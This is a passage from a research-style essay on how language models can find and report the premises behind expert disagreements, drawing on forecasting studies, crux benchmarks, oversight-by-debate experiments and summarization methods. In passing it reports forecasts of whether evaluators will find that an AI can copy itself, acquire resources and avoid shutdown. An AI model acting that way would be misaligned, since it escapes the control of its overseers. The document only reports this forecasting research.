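| Discount on future welfare (δ) | 2.3%, passes | 4.1%, fails |
| Falling value of extra consumption (η) | 2.7%, fails | 3.0%, fails |
| g and δ | 3.0%, fails | 2.7%, fails |
| g and η | 4.1%, fails | 2.3%, passes |
| δ and η | 3.6%, fails | 2.1%, passes |

Starting from Stern's inputs, changing growth and δ together also reverses the recommendation, although changing either alone does not. Starting from Nordhaus's inputs, no single change reverses it, but changing η together with either of the other two does. A model that tested only one premise at a time from Nordhaus's inputs would wrongly report that none of the three matters. Testing every combination of ten premises would take over a thousand substitutions, so testing each premise and each pair, which takes 55, seems a reasonable compromise.

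### How much of a gap one premise explains

When experts give probabilities, we can calculate the size of a crux. Suppose A and B are now forecasting whether the project will open on schedule. A says 60% and B says 20%. Let X be the claim that the national government will pay half the cost. If X is true, A would say 65% and B 50%. If X is false, A would say 25% and B 15%. So settling X cuts the 40-point gap to 15 points if X is true and to 10 if it is false.

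Neither analyst has said how likely the government is to pay, but their other numbers imply it. Each forecast must be an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the analyst's belief in X:

P(opens) = P(X) × P(opens if X) + (1 − P(X)) × P(opens if not X)

Solving for P(X) gives

P(X) = [P(opens) − P(opens if not X)] / [P(opens if X) − P(opens if not X)]

The implied probability that the money comes is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.65 − 0.25), or 87.5%, for A and (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.50 − 0.15), or about 14%, for B. The hidden premise is that A more or less assumes the money will come, while B assumes it won't.

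| | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| If the government pays | 65% | 50% | 15 |
| If it doesn't | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| Implied belief that it will pay | 87.5% | 14% | 73 |

The substitution test gives a consistent result. With B's belief about the funding, A's forecast falls to about 31%, and with A's belief, B's rises to about 46%. The funding premise therefore accounts for 26 to 29 of the 40 points. The rest of the gap remains because A is more optimistic than B whether or not the money arrives, so they probably disagree about at least one more premise, perhaps about construction delays.

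Once the funding decision is known, the analyst who predicted it wrongly will revise their forecast more. If the government pays, A's forecast rises from 60% to 65% and B's from 20% to 50%. It would be misleading to write that both analysts would revise their forecasts substantially, because only one of them will.

This calculation needs three numbers from each analyst, but expert reports rarely contain even one. A model can estimate the missing numbers from the text, but then the 87.5% depends partly on the model's estimates, and the model has to state this in the synthesis.

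### The value of information

A model with twenty candidate cruxes needs some way to rank them. The usual measure is value of information, the expected fall in uncertainty about one question from learning the answer to another. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

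H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If a crux has probability q of a "yes", and the forecast would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, then

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose a forecast stands at 0.40 and the two answers to a candidate crux are equally likely:

| Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Uncertainty now (bits) | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Value of information |
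|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
| 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 |

The value of a crux grows roughly with the square of how far it moves the forecast. The first crux moves the forecast fifteen times as far as the second, so it is about 250 times as valuable. A ranked list of premises therefore usually has a natural cutoff.

Value of information has a serious shortcoming as a measure of disagreement. Learning about the funding would remove most of the gap between A and B, but by this formula it is worth only about 0.05 bits to A and 0.06 to B. Each already feels fairly sure about the funding and so doesn't expect to learn much. If A were certain that the government would pay and B were certain that it wouldn't, the value would be zero for both. Ethical premises are often like this, since someone convinced that future people count equally doesn't expect next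 year's data to change their mind.

For a synthesis, it probably makes more sense to calculate the value for the reader than for the analysts. A reader who gives the funding a 50% chance would gain about 0.12 bits from learning the answer under A's conditional forecasts, or 0.10 under B's, roughly twice what the analysts would gain.

Another solution is to measure the disagreement directly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use a second score, value of discrimination, which measures how much less two people would expect to disagree about an event once they knew the answer to another question. In their example, Alice gives an event a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think it is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The growth question gets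 99.3% of the highest possible score because knowing the answer would remove almost all of their disagreement. The paper calls such a question a convergent crux. A question with a negative score is a divergent crux, and its answer would push the two people further apart. A synthesizer should expect to find some divergent cruxes, and should not promise readers that more evidence will bring the experts together.

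### What the cruxes explained in a real dispute

Rosenberg and colleagues applied both measures to a dispute over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. They recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all of whom worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. A journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

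The exchange between the two groups hardly changed their minds. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Several people who did update credited outside events, such as governments' response to GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as that group would have.

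The project collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and had participants forecast the most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The best convergent crux was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The funding premise in the constructed example removes around two thirds of its gap, which shows how much tidier constructed examples are than real disagreements.

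The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. This table gives the value of information for some of the questions as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The figures are group medians.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will respected researchers on AI alignment change their minds about the risk? | 2.43 | 0.00 |
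| Will major powers go to war? | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Will an evaluator find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Will superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Will technologies capable of causing extinction be in prospect? | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Will economic growth in the United States average more than 4%? | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The growth question shows how a synthesizer could go wrong. People discuss it constantly in connection with AI risk, so a model asked for the cruxes of this dispute would quite likely name it, even though it was worth nothing to the median member of either group.

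The top question for the skeptics, and one of the top two for the concerned group, was whether people they trust would change their minds. That is sensible to watch for, but it isn't a premise of anyone's argument. A reader who learns that the skeptics would follow the superforecasters still doesn't know why the superforecasters aren't worried. Other questions have a milder version of this problem. A forecaster who doesn't think strict AI rules do any harm might still become more worried if a government passes them, because they suggest that something alarming happened first. A high value of information means that an answer would be good evidence, but neither side's argument has to rest on it, so a synthesizer still needs the reconstructed arguments.

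Premises that no event before 2030 will settle seem to divide the groups more deeply. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups also differed on timing. Asked when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes, the two groups' forecasts were 40% and 30%, which is hardly a disagreement. A reader would learn more from a synthesis that surfaced the premise about timing than from any of the 2030 questions.

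The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much premises in general explain. It comes from one dispute, 22 people and questions with a deadline seven years away. The median skeptic's forecast was also so close to zero that large updates were almost impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that combined several cruxes, so nobody knows whether five of them together would explain 25% of the gap, more or less than that.

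Other experts who have worked with their opponents report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. One answer in the last group was that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. A synthesis can report this as a difference of scope without anyone having to concede.

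### Can models find informative cruxes?

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test whether a model can name a question whose answer will matter. It uses 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each one, a model reads up to ten news articles and proposes a yes-or-no question that should be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model then searches later news for the answer and when it became known. The score depends on how far the market's average price moved between the 24 hours before the answer became known and the 24 hours after. A question that nobody could settle scores zero.

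Only one answer ever comes true, so the formula for value of information can't be applied to a single crux. Instead, a move from p to p′ scores

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

In the earlier example, a move from 0.40 to 0.70 scores 0.265 and a move to 0.10 scores 0.326. Their average is 0.296, the same as the value of information. This equality holds for any crux as long as market prices don't drift in a predictable direction, so the average over many cruxes estimates how informative a model's cruxes are. The right-hand column below converts each average into the equivalent swing, up or down, in a forecast that starts at 50%.

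| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent swing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moment chosen at random | 0.007 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest of eight models | 0.009 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the highest | 0.016 | 7 |
| Largest market move, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 21 |

Only the three models from GPT-5.4 upwards beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for running eight tests. The hindsight score isn't a realistic target, because some of the largest moves come from surprises that nobody could have asked about. Still, the models were much better at writing questions that somebody could settle (86% to 95%, depending on the model) than questions whose answers mattered. Scores rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.90, so newer models would probably do better.

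Small differences in wording had large effects. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, so the second scored 0.002 bits. Wording also matters in a synthesis, where the 2.33% threshold is much more useful to a reader than "the right discount rate is low".

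The market score has obvious weaknesses as a proxy, since other news can move the price on the same day and the method can't measure the quality of any individual crux. Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes were useful by giving other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, which reduced the average squared error of those models' forecasts from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less despite a similar market score, apparently because many of them were about announcements and statements of intent, which can coincide with a market move without being strong evidence about the outcome.

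CruxBench covers only part of the task. The models did not have to compare conflicting experts or reconstruct their arguments, and the cruxes had to be events in the near future, which excludes nearly every premise about method, definitions or values. In a much smaller, less formal test at a forecasting conference in 2023, Molly found that people rated a fine-tuned GPT-3.5's cruxes as more informative than those written by other attendees. The raters were guessing at the effect of each answer, and it is easier to score well on such guesses than on a market.

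### Asking for cruxes or comparing arguments

The easiest way to find cruxes is to describe the question to a model and ask what people are likely to disagree about. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested this on the models' own disagreements. They had a model forecast each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament nine times, using different combinations of scouting reports. A model then compared every pair of forecasts for a game and extracted the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, the forecasting model read all the scouting reports and predicted those questions.

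To compare the two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and grouped those that the same evidence would settle. On average, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a group with only one crux can never contain cruxes from both lists. So they kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from, which gave an overlap of 39.2%. The predicted and real cruxes therefore overlapped less than two lists made by randomly splitting the combined list would have. On 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling.

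For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, which could apply to almost any basketball game. One point the forecasts actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. But vagueness wasn't the whole problem, because asking for more specific cruxes left the overlap at about 17% and narrowed the gap only by lowering the shuffled figure.

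Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than predicting them, though a single forecast missed many. In basketball the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% when shuffled, and on Metaculus it was 48.5%, compared with 44.0%, about what a random sample of the real cruxes would give.

These cruxes are a model's own, so the result doesn't show how well a model can predict where two economists will differ. Economists have published a good deal about their disagreements, which might make those disagreements easier to predict. The forecasters and predictors in the main tests were also small models, and on Metaculus the predictor didn't have the search results used in the forecasts. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may have been trivial.

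With those reservations, the result suggests that comparing the sources' actual arguments works better than asking a model what the dispute is probably about. Comparing them in pairs is still manageable with several sources. Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, but the cruxes repeated so often that each game had only about 28 distinct ones.

The method of Reber and colleagues would need two changes to work on expert sources. They asked for objective, verifiable facts, which would exclude the ethical part of the discount rate, so the instruction would have to allow ethical premises too. Their method also looks for the disagreement in the text itself, but neither A nor B mentions a rate, so the model would have to compare the reconstructed arguments, with the hidden premises filled in.

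### Letting the sources' advocates settle it

Two models that disagree could try to resolve the crux as well as identify it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In ordinary debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns, and a weaker model judged. In Disagreement Resolution, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's, until they agreed or reached five turns.

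| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1 |
| The more accurate strong model alone | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution clearly beat debate, but the other comparisons make the result less impressive. Two independent arguments, with no discussion, produced most of the gain. Trusting the more accurate model would have done slightly better than the full procedure, although in practice one may not know which model that is. Disagreement Resolution and debate also differ in whether a model can change its answer, so the experiment can't show how much the search for a crux itself contributed.

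The models eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore almost never corrected them when they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fell into this trap so often that judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with 57% when the judges read independent arguments.

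All of these questions have a known answer, so reaching agreement is a reasonable goal. But two models representing A and B might converge on a rate of 2.5%, and the reader would never learn that the experts had disagreed. A synthesizer could borrow the step in which each side names the crux, then report the crux instead of seeking agreement. Whether debate is any better as a source of training rewards is a separate question, because a reward can favour the argument that exposes a premise over the one that wins.

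## Writing a synthesis that shows the premises

A model that has found the cruxes can still fail to make them clear in its synthesis. Writing the synthesis involves choosing what to put first, how many premises to include, whether to add an opinion and whether to give a verdict.

### Order and length

The obvious way to organize a synthesis is source by source, with A's argument first and then B's, and models seem to lean this way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models stayed closer to the order of the source text, while people reorganized more and wrote shorter summaries. Raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent. A summary can therefore read well and still be less informative, though the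 study doesn't show that reorganizing caused the difference.

Ordering by crux puts A's 1.4% next to B's 4%, while ordering by source puts them in separate paragraphs and leaves the reader to compare them. But ordering by crux breaks up each expert's reasoning, which matters when the premises depend on one another, as Nordhaus argued that δ and η do. A reasonable compromise is to give each source's conclusion in a sentence, then discuss the cruxes in order of how much they shift those conclusions. If the sources answer different questions, there is no crux to order by, so ordering by source is better.

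The ranking of cruxes usually shows how many premises the synthesis should state. For A and B, one is enough. In the forecasting example, the funding premise accounted for 26 to 29 of the 40 points between the two analysts, so the synthesis should name it and add that 11 to 14 points remain unexplained. Otherwise a reader would assume that funding explains the whole gap. The remaining premises can go in an appendix.

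The 2.33% threshold follows from figures that both analysts accept, so it can go first. The model should give its opinion about which rate is right only after presenting both sides' premises, and should label that opinion as its own. An invented rating in the first sentence of a stock report changed models' assessments of the company, and an early verdict could easily affect human readers too.

### One speaker for each document

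Processing each source separately before writing any prose can help keep a minority source from disappearing. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) does this for yes-or-no questions on which documents disagree, such as whether law school is worth it. Its system is modeled on a panel discussion. A planner reads the three most relevant passages of each document and chooses topics, such as tuition costs and the job market. For each topic, a moderator picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one. A "speaker", a model call that works from a single document, searches its document with that question and returns facts marked "yes" or "no". The system collects these facts in an outline and writes the summary from it.

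Balepur and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions, with about ten documents per question. Every summary had to cite its documents, so they could measure how many it used and how evenly it drew on the two sides. These are the results for 183 debate questions, with three paragraphs per summary. Imbalance is the distance from an equal split between "yes" and "no" documents (a KL divergence), so zero is perfectly even.

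| Method | Documents cited in the summary (%) | Documents cited per paragraph (%) | Imbalance, summary | Imbalance, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 58.8 | 28.0 | 0.209 | 0.434 |
| Summarize each document, then merge | 78.7 | 36.4 | 0.091 | 0.298 |
| Revise each paragraph one document at a time | 61.5 | 47.1 | 0.242 | 0.313 |
| MoDS | 87.2 | 60.7 | 0.070 | 0.126 |

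The paragraph columns matter most, because summarizing each document and then merging the summaries gives a fairly balanced whole made of lopsided paragraphs. A reader gets one side's view of tuition and the other side's view of jobs. Across all the tests, MoDS cited 38% more documents per paragraph than the next-best method. Seventy-six people also rated a sample of the summaries. On the debate questions, they rated MoDS's paragraphs 3.84 out of 5 for balance, against 2.78 for the single prompt, but slightly lower for readability (4.21 against 4.44).

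Separate speakers made the largest difference. On the other set of questions, which came from web searches, the outline covered 79% of the documents with separate speakers and 47% when one prompt handled all the documents. The outline also helped. When every speaker answered on every topic, replacing the outline with free-form paragraphs cut the share of documents cited per paragraph from 75% to 60%. These tests used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and newer models probably miss fewer documents in a long prompt.

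The speakers in MoDS only report what their documents contain. They don't defend positions against one another, so the poor results from debates with assigned advocates aren't evidence against this design.

The outline still doesn't show the hidden premises. In one example, about whether electric vehicles benefit individuals and governments, an entry under "no" is that a buyer must pay $5,000 more to save half a ton of carbon a year. If the car lasts ten years, that comes to $1,000 a ton. This fact counts against electric vehicles only on the premise that avoiding a ton of carbon is worth less than $1,000, and someone who valued it more would file the same fact under "yes". The speaker can't find this premise by searching, because it isn't in the text.

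Citing both sides equally is also a poor goal when the evidence strongly favors one side, since it would create false balance. Balepur and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the task to questions on which both answers are equally valid, so a separate step has to identify those questions first.

### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues go further and settle the combined position before the model writes anything. They tested this on films. For each of 914 films, with an average of 94 short reviews, a model scored every critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The method then considers every possible verdict w, which marks each aspect as either 0 or 1, and calculates its total distance from the critics:

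D(w) = Σ_c Σ_j |w_j − c_j|

Here c_j is critic c's score for aspect j, and w_j is the verdict on that aspect. The method picks the verdict with the smallest total, or averages the tied verdicts if there are several. A language model then writes a sentence for each aspect of the verdict, such as one praising the performances, and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

In the film experiment, this comes very close to majority voting, though Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. Nothing links the aspects, so choosing the best value for each one separately gives the smallest total. That value is 1 whenever the critics' average score is above one half. If every score is 0 or 1, this is a majority vote. If 60 of 94 critics like a film's pacing, the verdict is that the pacing is good, just as it would be if all 94 liked it, and the model that writes the summary receives no information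 about the other 34.

A judge model scored the summaries from 0 to 10. "Coverage" is how completely a summary includes the critics' opinions, and "contrast" is how clearly it shows that they disagreed. In the comparison method, Fusion-of-N, the model receives all the reviews and writes one summary.

| Model | Coverage, all reviews | Coverage, merged | Contrast, all reviews | Contrast, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
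| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging greatly improved the two Llama models' results, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. Part of the Llama models' improvement has little to do with disagreement, because seven short sentences are easier to handle than 94 reviews. When given the full set of reviews for the film *The Words*, both Llama models responded with programming code or instructions instead of a summary.

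The high contrast scores are harder to explain, because the merged verdict contains no disagreement between critics. The merged summaries of *The Words* contrast strong performances with a weak plot, but every critic could agree with that assessment. The judge may have credited this kind of contrast. GPT-5 did better when given the reviews themselves, and when Aghaebe and colleagues read a sample of summaries, they found that GPT's explicitly separated majority from minority opinions. Merging removes the information needed to separate them.

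For analysts A and B, the method would return a tie on whether the project should go ahead. If a third analyst sided with B, it would return "no", still without mentioning the discount rate.

Belief merging can also use constraints that link the claims, and these would be more useful for premises. Averaging Stern's and Nordhaus's inputs to the Ramsey equation separately gives a discount rate of about 3.0%, while averaging their rates gives 3.2%, so the averaged inputs contradict the averaged rate. Requiring the merged rate to follow from the merged inputs would remove the contradiction, but the result would still be a compromise that neither of them holds.

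Both systems settle the content in a structured form before writing, an approach worth copying here even though neither was built to recover hidden premises. For this task, the structure could be a table with one row per crux, showing each source's position, where that position comes from, and what happens to the conclusion when the positions are swapped. The model would write only from the table, and a second pass could check that every premise in the prose has a row.

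### Provenance labels

A provenance label tells the reader whether a premise was stated by the source, inferred from its argument or supplied by the model. Each label calls for different wording and a different check:

| Label | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "A puts the cost at $10 billion." | Find the passage. |
| Inferred | "A's figure implies a discount rate of about 1.4%." | Repeat the derivation. |
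| Supplied | "Neither passage mentions it, but some governments prescribe a rate." | Find an outside source. |

A label shows where a premise came from, not how likely it is to be true. A almost certainly used the inferred 1.4% in its calculation, while a figure that A states outright could be wrong. A model that is unsure about an inference should say so separately.

Some premises are hard to label. Analyst B's 4% is "inferred", but any explanation of why B chose 4% is "supplied". A premise that an expert stated in a different publication can be labeled "stated" if the synthesis names that publication. If Nordhaus's 4% comes only from the model's training, the label is "supplied" until the model finds the letter in which he gave that figure. The model should write "neither passage gives a rate", not "neither analyst gives a rate", unless it has searched the full reports.

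The verbs matter as much as the labels, since "the forecast needs X" is less likely to create a straw man than "the author believes X". In the funding example, it would be more accurate for a model to write that A's three forecasts fit together only if the chance of government funding is about 87.5% than to write that A believes the government will pay. "Ignores" is an accusation, and "assumes" is ambiguous because many readers take it to mean that the author was careless.

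"Needs" can also be too strong, because it means the conclusion fails without the premise. If any of several premises would support the conclusion equally well, "would follow if" is safer.

### A smoothed paragraph, rewritten

A model that smooths might write this about the two analysts:

> Both analysts see significant long-term benefits from the project. Estimates of its value depend on the assumptions used, but on balance the evidence suggests it could be a worthwhile investment if decision-makers weigh the costs carefully.

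The synthesis has no numerical errors, but only because it gives no numbers. "Both analysts" hides B's recommendation against the project. "The assumptions used" implies that premises matter but doesn't name any. "On balance" suggests that the two views were weighed, but the conclusion is A's.

With labels, it could read:

> The project is worth its $10 billion cost only if future benefits should be discounted by less than about 2.33% a year (inferred). Analyst A recommends the project and analyst B opposes it, though both expect it to prevent $100 billion of damage in 100 years (stated). A values that benefit at $24.9 billion today and B values it at $2.0 billion, which implies annual discount rates of about 1.4% and 4% (inferred). Neither passage explains the choice of rate. Economists usually base it on market returns, or on expected growth and the weight they give to later generations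 (supplied).

This version is more than twice as long, but its first sentence can stand alone, which is useful because many people will read or forward nothing else. Labeling every sentence would become irritating in a longer synthesis, so it may be enough to label the cruxes and rely on verb choice elsewhere.

### Rules from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem because they write for officials who can't check the sources and may act on a single page. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs contained unexplained confidence language. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress in 2004 to require reviews of analysts' methods, and the directive ICD 203 implemented the requirement in 2007.

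The later version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They have to list only the assumptions that are the "linchpin of an argument" or that fill an important gap in the information. For each of these, they should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name developments that would change the judgment.

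That is close to a definition of a crux, except that the directive covers the analyst's own assumptions. On disagreements between agencies, it says only that analysts should fully consider significant ones and bring them to the customer's attention. An analyst could comply by reporting that two agencies disagree, without finding the premise that divides them. The directive also doesn't show that following it improves decisions.

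Analysts also use the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and list the premises it relies on, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and when it might not be. They keep the ones whose failure would undermine the conclusion.

For analyst A, this check would produce the discount rate, but also the $100 billion of damage. Even at A's 1.4%, the project fails if the damage is below about $40 billion. A search for cruxes misses this because B accepts the same figure. Experts can share a mistake, so a synthesis that reports only what divides them can leave out the premise that matters most to the decision. The labelled paragraph above has this flaw. One more sentence would fix it:

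> Both analysts take the $100 billion figure as given. At any discount rate above zero, the project is worthwhile only if the damage is well over $10 billion, and at A's rate the damage must be about $40 billion.

A reader in a hurry needs only the second half. The same test applied to the cost shows that A's recommendation would hold at any cost up to $24.9 billion, so a moderate overrun matters less.

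### Developers' rules on contested questions

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle disputes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can override. According to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the defaults in the February 2025 version include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. That version uses politics as an example of why defaults are necessary, since a neutral stance can conflict with helping a user who wants a debate. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention a clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

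In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid false balance and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

These rules fit the task reasonably well. They suggest that a model should correct analyst C's decimal point without hesitation but be slow to say how much future people's welfare counts. However, a model could satisfy them by reporting only that A supports the project and B opposes it. The smoothed paragraph also sounds neutral, even though it favors A. Training a model to surface premises therefore requires a more specific rule than neutrality, for example that the model should name the premise a disagreement depends on and say what follows from each position on it.

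A model's default of withholding opinions is also less of a problem here than it might seem, because the threshold lets the model state the consequences of an ethical view precisely without endorsing the view.

### Readers who want an answer

The practical objection to showing the premises is that people ask for a synthesis because they have a decision to make. A minister with ten minutes wants to know whether to fund the project, and a paragraph about discount rates can look like a way of avoiding the question. The intelligence directive supports this objection, because in it ODNI tells analysts to put a clear main message first and not to avoid difficult judgments as a way to reduce the risk of being wrong.

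Often the model can answer the question directly. If the project cost $1 billion, it would pass at both analysts' rates, so the synthesis should say yes and mention the disagreement briefly. If the reader has already settled the crux, as the finance ministry has with its 2% rate, the model can apply the reader's premise and say yes. If the crux is a factual question that the evidence clearly settles, the model should state the answer.

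In the remaining cases, the crux is open and the reader hasn't taken a position, so the answer has to be conditional, but it can still be definite. Anyone with a rate in mind can get an answer from "Yes below a discount rate of 2.33%, no above it." They can't get one from "It depends on the assumptions." "Yes, if the discount rate is low" is hardly better, because A and B could each think their own rate is low.

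A threshold is less helpful to a reader who can't decide between the two rates, so the model can offer a second condition. If the reader treats 1.4% and 4% as the only candidates and averages the present values, the project passes if 1.4% gets at least 35% of the weight. This brings back averaging, which may not suit an ethical disagreement, but the reader now chooses the weights and can see the averaging step. If the reader still wants the model's verdict, the model can give one, labelled as its own, and state the rate it used.

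Arguments in prose rarely yield a number. Suppose two doctors disagree about giving an 80-year-old a drug that was tested only in people under 65. The best available answer may be that the drug is worth giving if older patients respond as younger ones did, and that no trial has tested whether they do. The treating doctor still has to decide today, but now knows which assumption the decision depends on and can look for reasons it might fail in this patient, such as weak kidneys.

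## Fine-tuning on reconstructed arguments

A detailed prompt can ask a model for everything described so far, but few users will write one, and models often omit assumptions they can identify. Fine-tuning might make this behavior the default. The closest known experiment trained small models to reconstruct single arguments and measured whether they improved at other reasoning tasks.

### The Arguinas dataset

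Ryu and colleagues built a training dataset, Arguinas, by running their reconstruction engine, GAAR, on 3,175 arguments from seven sources. About a third of the arguments came from two editions of a debating handbook, the website ProCon.org and a New York Times debate column. Others came from a collection of persuasive texts by people and Claude models. OpenAI's models wrote the arguments in the remaining two sources, one of which contains deliberate fallacies.

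The average reconstruction has about eight premises, and GPT-5.2 judged 41% of them to be hidden. The share was 52% for the handbook's 2010 edition and 38% for the ordinary model-written arguments, so models seem to state a larger share of their premises than people do.

Many of these hidden premises probably just link other premises. The reconstructions that Ryu and colleagues print, excluding an example with a formal fallacy, contain 33 premises, 13 of which are if-then statements that lead to the next step. Some of these links are worth debating, such as the claim that health officials who simplify their message about salt are deceiving the public. Others are close to the trivial conditional, such as one that lists four claims about animal experiments after an "if" and concludes that the experiments are wrong. A model trained on Arguinas learns to write both kinds.

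### Results by model and task

Ryu and colleagues trained models in two ways. In the first, they took a base model, which can continue text but hasn't learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on Arguinas and then on a target task. They compared it with a base model fine-tuned only on the target task. In the second, they took an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with, fine-tuned it on Arguinas and tested it without training on the target task.

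Each cell shows the score without Arguinas, followed by the score with it. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in rows marked with an asterisk, which show macro-F1.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better argument* | 39.4 → 41.0 | 35.0 → 37.8 | 34.7 → 36.4 | 22.4 → 33.8 |
| Pick the more convincing argument | 92.4 → 92.8 | 92.5 → 92.9 | 77.7 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 77.6 |
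| Judge persuasiveness | 53.8 → 56.0 | 53.3 → 56.7 | 52.5 → 53.4 | 50.6 → 52.6 |
| Judge whether a conclusion is novel* | 52.0 → 52.5 | 53.1 → 53.4 | 49.3 → 53.6 | 49.7 → 47.5 |
| Pick the right hidden premise | 86.5 → 90.8 | 91.7 → 92.6 | 71.7 → 73.8 | 70.0 → 74.3 |
| Judge a legal argument* | 47.2 → 58.5 | 54.7 → 62.9 | 65.4 → 61.8 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Answer logic questions | 74.1 → 79.0 | 84.5 → 85.4 | 81.3 → 81.1 | 69.4 → 73.1 |

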